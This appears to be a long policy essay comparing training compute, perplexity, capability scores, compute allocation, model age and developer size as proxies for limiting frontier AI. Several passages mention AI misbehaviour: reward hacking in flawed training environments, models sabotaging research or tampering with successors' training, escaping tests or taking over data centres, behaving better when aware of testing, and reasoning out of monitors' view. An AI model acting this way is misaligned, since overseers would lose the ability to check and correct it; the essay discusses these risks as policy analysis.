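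So compute clearly matters. How much it matters depends on which of their figures one quotes:

| What Mertens and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of score differences among all 809 models that compute explains | 32% |
| The same share among major developers' models only | 45% |
| Share of frontier performance that compute explains | 80–90% |
| Efficiency gap between a developer's more and less efficient models | 41-fold |

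Supporters of compute limits will probably quote the 80 to 90 percent and critics the 32 percent, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Mertens and colleagues got the smaller one by asking why some models score higher than others. For the frontier, they took the best-scoring models from the beginning and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and estimated that compute accounted for 77 and 88 percent of their scores, respectively. This is decent evidence that record-breaking models have needed a lot of compute, although it rests on only two models.

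The 41-fold gap is a bigger problem for a ceiling. It compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after allowing for developer and release period. The EU's and California's thresholds are only tenfold apart, so a model trained with just under the lower threshold can plausibly outperform one trained with just over the higher. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Specialisation probably explains some of this variation, because a model tuned for other tasks will look inefficient on a general exam, but a developer could also specialise in something dangerous.

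All these studies have trouble with the models that matter most. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, warns that the trends leave out many top performers, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates instead, for the same reason. Dates work tolerably because newer models have usually also used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* implies this when it reports that general capability correlates strongly with both date and compute. Because compute has grown over time, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from everything else that developers learned in the meantime.

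### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote her critique, thinks governments have put too much faith in scale. She points out that Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23, another model with 8 billion weights, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with no more than 13 billion weights rose from an average of 39 percent to 77 percent in about two years.

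These examples compare model sizes, but the laws limit compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama therefore outperformed Falcon with less than a twentieth of the weights but roughly a fifth of the compute. It was also several months newer, so it benefited from newer methods. Hooker's conclusion still holds after this correction, but it is weaker.

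Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. They suggest using compute to find the 10 or 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Both answers work well for a reporting law but don't help a ceiling much. A ceiling is supposed to stop people from ever reaching a certain level of capability, so designating a dangerous model after it has been trained is too late.

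### Gains after pretraining

The scaling laws describe pretraining, but developers now get a growing share of their results from work done after it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most 14 percent for the language models they knew of. Yet they cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, and thought later enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

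A year later, about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went to post-training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably wouldn't have predicted this shift a year earlier. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the final weights unless there is a specific reason to exclude it.

OpenAI's models from 2025 are the clearest case of a model outperforming one trained with more compute. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large pretrained model, but OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to an Epoch AI data analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that it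 used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, since a company that learns how to use more compute in post-training will probably do so.

If post-training does grow in this way, a rule that counts it can still track capability to some extent. Inference is harder to deal with, because a user can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce a hundred answers and pick the best, and none of that computation appears in the training total. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because users do most of it, which makes sense for rules aimed at developers. But leaving it out creates a gap in a ceiling, since someone could train a model just under the limit and then use a lot of computation to run it.

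In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the best fit to three measures of capability was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't show how much each contributed to recent progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

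Pretraining still matters, though. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that took about 2 percent of the original compute. Even a model with 125 million weights reached 63 percent. But small models like these seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. A plausible reading is that post-training that uses little compute can add a particular skill, while broad competence still requires a large pretraining run. If so, limits on training compute would be more useful against superintelligence than against a single dangerous skill.

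### From capability to danger

Suppose two companies train identical models with 10^26 operations each. One company keeps its model on its own servers, blocks questions about weapons and watches for suspicious customers. The other publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. The second model is much more likely to help a terrorist. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute models or how widely people adopt them.

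A model's danger also depends on its users' intent. A model that helps scientists find new medicines may also help someone find new poisons. How often that happens depends on how many people want to poison others, how competent they are, and how well their victims are defended. Heim and Koessler mention the strength of public institutions and whether AI is more useful to attackers or defenders. A hacking model is less of a threat if defenders have already used a similar one to find and fix the same flaws. More capable models may reduce some risks because they make fewer mistakes, although people then rely on them for more important things. Heim and Koessler found no data on which effect is larger.

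A company's safeguards may also matter only for a while. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year through open models that run on a personal computer.

All of this applies most clearly to misuse. Capability and danger are probably more closely linked for the loss of control that MIRI fears. A superintelligent system that pursued its own goals could be dangerous without a malicious customer, and even without being released, because it might escape during training or internal testing. Safeguards would still help, but they would have to restrain the system itself. People disagree about compute limits partly because they have different catastrophes in mind.

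### A closer look or a hard stop

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue against using compute as a ceiling. They would like regulators to limit risk itself, as American aviation rules do by allowing failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this, they would have companies rely mainly on capability tests, and add safeguards or pause when a model crosses a capability threshold. They call compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", even further removed from harm than capability is. They would use it to decide which models get a closer look, but never by itself to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

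This rests on a principle from Heim and Koessler that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. A developer that takes precautions because of a compute threshold should be free to drop them if tests then find no danger. The EU's law allows a company to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, but a ceiling on training compute would not.

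Many people who support compute thresholds accept this division. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends them for duties such as registration, where a mistake does almost no harm, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a rule restricts what developers can do with a model. Dean Ball, the critic of the superintelligence statement, similarly thinks they were fine for getting a few large companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for anything that imposes a real burden (*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Hyperdimensional). Hooker doubts that the present thresholds are good enough even as a filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) surveys the literature and finds no consensus on whether to use compute, avoid it or combine it with something else.

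Supporters of a ceiling don't claim that compute is an accurate measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it "a pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy", and observes that aviation regulators can calculate risks from a long history of flights and known kinds of failure, while advanced AI has no comparable record. MIRI says it would ideally limit capabilities directly, but objects that tests on a finished model may come too late. If so, a limit that applies before training would be more useful, even if it is less exact.

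MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it leaves out that the compute needed to reach the cliff shrinks as methods improve, so developers who stay below a fixed number of FLOP may still get closer to the edge. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research for this reason. MIRI admits that "nobody knows" how many FLOP a superintelligence would take, and that any particular ceiling is a gamble.

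The dispute is largely about whether there will be time to react after a model becomes dangerous and before it does serious harm. If there will be, Koessler and colleagues' approach is better because it stops fewer harmless projects. MIRI's objection would be much weaker if tests of unfinished models regularly gave warning of what the finished ones could do. If dangerous abilities kept appearing without warning, or models kept escaping their test environments, the case for a ceiling would be stronger.

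The two uses of compute also depend on different assumptions. A trigger works if the next dangerous model is likely to be among those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently fit this pattern, though GPT-5 is an exception, if not a small model. A ceiling works only if nobody can build a catastrophic system below the limit. The 41-fold spread in efficiency suggests that this would require either a very low limit or a freeze on better methods. If the spread narrowed once research stopped, that would support MIRI's position, but no government has tried such a freeze.

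## Other things a regulator could measure

Better methods let developers build stronger models without more compute, and a compute limit doesn't account for the improvement. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology news site 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier but fall below the threshold in the California and New York laws.

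Regulators could measure something closer to what a model can do, such as how well it predicts text or how it scores on tests. They could also regulate the company based on how it divides up its chips, which models it uses for research, or how much it spends.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model reads a three-word sentence, "The dog barks", and gives the correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the numbers used in *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, a short tutorial. Their product is 0.03, and the cube root of 0.03 is about 0.31, the model's typical probability for a correct word. Perplexity is one divided by that, or about 3.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick each word from 3.2 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

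The loss in the scaling laws is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the model in the example has a loss of about 1.17. Researchers use the two almost interchangeably, because anything that lowers one lowers the other.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. If so, a regulator could follow the main source of new abilities by tracking how well models predict data.

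Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses for 13 models on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of around 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Anthropic later scored several of the same models on its own capability scale, where higher is better. The table combines those scores with OpenAI's losses, as 机器之心 and overfeed.news report them.

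| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. (They work at METR, which tests frontier models.) At the faster rate, a company with a loss of 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which leaves little time to agree on a limit.

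The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not propose numbers for the limits.

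Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the idea more broadly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

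Perplexity is poorly suited to that purpose. A regulator could use it to compare how well two models predict text, but not to compare either model with a person at running a company or designing a virus. Language models are also much better than people at guessing the next word, so by this measure AI became superhuman years ago.

A limit on perplexity has a big advantage over a limit on compute because it accounts for better pretraining methods. It stops developers at the same quality of prediction, however little compute they used to reach it. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

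Developers can also forecast a planned model's loss from smaller runs and measure it during training, so they could stop before crossing a limit. They would know the loss before starting reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

But a regulator would have to guess where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can look back and see that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of around 0.76, but nobody can reliably predict whether the ability to take over a data centre begins at 0.70 or 0.60.

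### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

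Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for a ceiling, which is meant to limit how capable models can be. It matters less for a trigger, because a very low loss is still a good reason to look at a model more closely.

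Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measured loss. A developer might change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on some other objective. Either could raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing by raising it.

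Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. It could still be arbitrarily capable. Inspectors would spot that trick immediately, but a developer could probably find subtler ones.

Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. If the scoring in one environment is flawed, heavy training can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task.

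For evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores improved from the smallest model to the largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

That evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which might explain some of its good behaviour. Better pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors that read the reasoning to check. Kaplan replies that the monitors will improve along with the models. He may be right, but four models from one company are too few to show which kind of training is safer.

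Anthropic is also concerned that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If the limit rises in steps, each step might then produce a sudden jump in capability.

### How much a perplexity limit would slow things down

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model each was built on. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from that perplexity and the release date. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

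At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 percent of the progress (margin of error 35 to 75 percent) would have continued under a limit. Ivanov infers that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

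Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect for a single rule. It would allow more time for research or negotiation, but models would keep getting more capable under the limit. A treaty meant to keep anyone from ever building superintelligence would need other measures as well.

### Comparing losses between companies

A common limit on loss would also require every company to use the same test. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so the published losses of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra don't mean that Anthropic is far ahead. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the loss curves.

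Comparing two models' perplexities can be misleading even on the same text, because models divide words into tokens differently. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first at predicting "The dog barks", but it splits "barks" into "bark" and "s". The same total error is then averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the perplexity is 2.4 instead of 3.2.

Engineers can fix this by dividing the total error by the number of characters, and Ivanov's figures include a similar correction. Agreeing on the test text might be harder. Ord objected that OpenAI's choice of code favours recent models, because developers now train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that code, web text and miscellaneous data gave much the same result for open models, which suggests that the choice matters less than Ord feared. Inspectors would have to keep the text secret, since a developer could train on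 it or deliberately avoid training on anything similar.

Regulators would also have to run the model, because a cloud company's records of chip use don't show the loss. The United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors test unfinished models that the two countries regard as national secrets, or trust each other's figures.

### A composite capability score

Regulators could test a finished model's abilities directly, but no single test stays useful long enough to base a rule on. One campaign group wants to use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a limit. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent without cheating. Once the best models all score near the top, regulators can't use the exam to distinguish between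 them.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a method examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and tests on the same scale and works even when no model has taken every test.

In a standard version of the method, each model has an ability C and each test has a difficulty D. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1, a model with ability 2 should score about 73 percent on a test of difficulty 1 and about 27 percent on a test of difficulty 3. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. When models master the old tests, researchers add harder ones to extend the scale.

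A score like this reflects everything a developer has done to improve a model, including reinforcement learning, so it correctly ranks o3 above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also combines the index with training compute data to estimate how much progress comes from better software. A regulator could use that estimate to keep a compute limit up to date.

Kaplan wants to replace a single loss limit with a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would keep loss as an early warning. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

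Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to manipulate than loss, because a company could only get a low score by making its product worse or lying about it. That is persuasive for products on sale, but the most worrying models may not be sold. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Customers can't check the reported score of an internal model. A government laboratory may not have customers at all, and it could give inspectors a deliberately weakened version of its model.

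The timing is also worse than for loss, because the score can only be measured after post-training. An average can hide a single dangerous skill, so inspectors would still need a separate test for each dangerous skill.

Another problem is that equal gains on the index may not bring equal increases in danger, even though it ranks models fairly well. Going from 140 to 150 might make a better tutor, while going from 190 to 200 might make a system that can run its own research programme. A limit also needs one official version of the index. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI*, a summary of the group's work, warns that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's in their public ones.

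*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A limit defined by capability tests would therefore become less reliable as the models became more dangerous.

### The share of compute spent on improving models

Besides its big training runs, a company uses computing power to run thousands of experiments, generate training data, and write code with its own models. Much of the progress in methods comes from this work, which a limit on single training runs doesn't restrict. Some proposals would therefore limit how much of a company's total compute goes into making models more capable.

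The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, published several options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026). The week before, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The paper's first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside users.

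Another of their options would let some research resume. A company would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of its compute to serve outside users and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including training new models. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, auditors would check only that the company published all the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions. Companies don't like giving useful discoveries to competitors, so they would have little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research. The government would track a capability index and adjust the percentages if models were still improving too fast.

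In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a more detailed plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each one and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research. The plan would cap the capabilities share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to prepare something more durable.

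Larsen and Dean see audited disclosure as useful whatever rule follows it. Companies currently have no way to prove that they are keeping a promise to slow down, and a competitor that suspects cheating has a reason to keep racing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how companies allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

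Capabilities work is hard to define precisely, as Larsen and Dean admit. They include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but acknowledge many edge cases. For example, a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably helps both safety and sales. Companies may also train on their conversations with customers, so the plan counts those conversations separately.

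A percentage limit also restricts companies less as they grow. If a company cut the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 60 percent to 15 and then doubled its total computing power twice, it would be using as much for that research as before. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total.

The rule would be even harder to apply in an agreement between rival states. A military laboratory has no outside users to receive 70 percent of its compute. Inspectors would also need to know what each job was for, which requires much deeper access than counting chips.

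### A minimum age for models that do AI research

Lifland and colleagues' other main option is a waiting period, with nine months as their best guess, between when a model finishes training and when companies can use it for AI research. This would slow the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, but companies could still train and sell newer models.

The delay would also give people time to find out whether a model was untrustworthy. A model might sabotage the research or tamper with the training so that its successor would share its goals, and the rule would postpone when a model capable of this got the chance.

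Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short version of this delay. From the end of November 2026, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, Landymore reports. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that frontier models gain 16.6 points a year on the capability index. At that pace, a nine-month rule would keep a company's research tools about 12 points behind its best model, while a 14-day wait keeps them about 0.6 points behind. Two weeks may be enough to run some safety tests, but it hardly slows the process of using AI models to build better ones.

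The date a model was finished is hard to define because developers keep updating models after the main training is over. If every update reset that date, companies couldn't fix a bug without losing the model for nine months. If updates didn't count, a company could declare a model finished early and keep improving it. Auditors would also have to know which model did which piece of work. They might get that from a company's logs, but a foreign government could easily keep a second, false set.

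The rule does not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Its value depends on the main danger being a runaway process of AI research.

### The size of the developer

Regulators could look at the company instead of the model. Dean Ball, who is sceptical of using compute thresholds for burdensome rules, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* suggests a trigger such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research and development. Banking regulators similarly put extra duties on the largest banks without first deciding which loans are dangerous.

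McCandlish's disclosure makes this proposal look better than it did in 2025. A spending threshold would cover Anthropic however little compute each Claude model took. It would also cover risks not tied to a particular model, such as poor security or careless internal use of unreleased systems. Accountants already know how to audit spending, and a young company with a small budget could be confident that the rules didn't apply to it. California already regulates partly by company size, with extra duties for developers with high revenue.

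Spending on its own is weak evidence of danger. A large company might spend billions on recommending videos, while a small one could cheaply give an open-weight model a dangerous skill. A company could also split itself into smaller firms to stay under a spending threshold, although competition and tax authorities have long experience with this tactic.

Regulators can use a company's size to decide whether it must follow a safety plan, but not to decide which systems it should be banned from building. A spending cap would be a poor way to stop superintelligence because it would forbid large harmless projects and allow a cheaper dangerous one. Governments could also hide spending on a secret project more easily than they could hide a huge data centre.

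### Choosing between them

Lifland and colleagues call their rules on compute shares, capability levels and model age "imperfect proxies" for the goal of reducing risk. They would rather limit risk directly and have outside assessors enforce the limit, but they think this needs more preparation.

Which proxy works best depends mostly on what inspectors can access. If they can work inside a company and test its unreleased models, a capability score is more informative than compute, and perplexity is a useful early warning. This may be realistic within one country, especially now that two leading companies have agreed to let evaluators in. Access between the United States and China is likely to be much worse, which favours training compute because outsiders can estimate it from chips and data centres. A treaty could combine measures, for example by limiting compute and adjusting the limit when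 capability scores rise, but the countries would have to negotiate and check each additional measure.

The table compares the measures on the tests for a good proxy.

| Measure | Follows the danger | Known in advance | Outsiders can check | Hard to manipulate | Spares harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, but less as methods improve | Yes | Yes, from records of chip use | Fairly | Mixed |
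| Perplexity | Well for pretraining, but misses reinforcement learning | Mostly, from forecasts and checks during training | Only by running the model on a shared secret text | No | Mixed, and would stop GPT-4.5 before o3 |
| Capability score | Well for general ability, poorly for single skills | No | Only by testing the finished model | Fairly for products on sale, less for secret models | Fairly well |
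| Share of compute | Indirectly, by slowing research | Yes | Only with auditors inside the company | Depends on the definition of capabilities work | Poorly, unless small developers are exempt |
| Model age | Only for runaway AI research | Yes | Only with internal logs | Depends on when training counts as finished | Well, since training and sales continue |
| Developer's size | Weakly | Yes | Yes for companies, from audited accounts | Fairly | Well for small firms, poorly for large ones |

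## Defining and counting a training run

A treaty that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP also has to specify how to count operations and which of a project's computations belong to the run. Otherwise, two honest engineers could calculate totals for the same project that differ several-fold.

### Two ways to count

Developers can count from the model, using the rule of six operations per weight per token. About two of the six go into the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the other four into working out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens:

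6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just over the ceiling, but the developer could comply by dropping 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the data. Llama-3 8B, at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been legal, although Meta trained it on six times as much text.

Developers can also calculate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they reached). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

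The operation count depends heavily on utilisation, which the developer usually knows best. At 50 percent, about 560,000 H100-hours produce 10^24 operations. A developer that claimed 30 percent would report only 6 × 10^23 for the same chip time, so a treaty also needs a way for outsiders to confirm the count.

The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for deciding who has to file a report. Under a ceiling, however, a developer could report 8 × 10^23 and actually use slightly more than 10^24 while staying within the margin. A treaty could require the top of the error range to stay below the limit, which would in practice lower the ceiling by almost a quarter.

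### One project, several totals

Most of the disagreement is about what to include. The table shows an invented project, with a running total as the drafters add each part.

| Part of the project | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Post-training | 1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Generating private training data | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Abandoned versions of the model | 5 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
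| Training the developer's larger model, which served as a teacher | 5 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) would leave out this project's post-training because there is so little of it. The European Commission would count the first three rows, which already put the project over a 10^24 ceiling, and would probably leave out the other two. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count all five.

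The Commission's rules are the only ones of these that a regulator uses. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

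### Post-training

If a limit covers only pretraining, a developer can stop just below it and then use as much compute as it likes for reinforcement learning. The European Commission avoids this by counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute the developer uses to modify the model after release. Developers must estimate the total before the large pretraining run and track it afterwards. If a 10^24 limit counted compute the same way, a developer that used 9.5 × 10^23 on pretraining would have 5 × 10^22 left for all later improvements.

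Pistillo and Villalobos think counting all fine-tuning is impractical. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent as much compute as the original training. Their proposal was about President Biden's executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold, but the reasoning applies to any such limit.

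The 15 percent comes from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of roughly −0.15. Loss varies randomly by about 1 percent, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2 percent improvement to be confident that a model has really improved. That requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, an increase of 14.4 percent.

This works for a developer that continues pretraining under another name, but it is less convincing for post-training that targets particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that can drastically improve performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute. Their exemption adds at most 15 percent to a model's compute, but that could improve a dangerous skill by much more than 15 percent.

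MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a tenth of the main ceiling (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It also defines any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

That definition matters because the treaty would let people keep using old models, however large. Without it, a company could take Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and train it further with another 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, the company could add only 10^23, or 0.02 percent of the original compute. This limit is strict by recent standards. If a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP went to post-training, that stage used about eight times the proposed limit.

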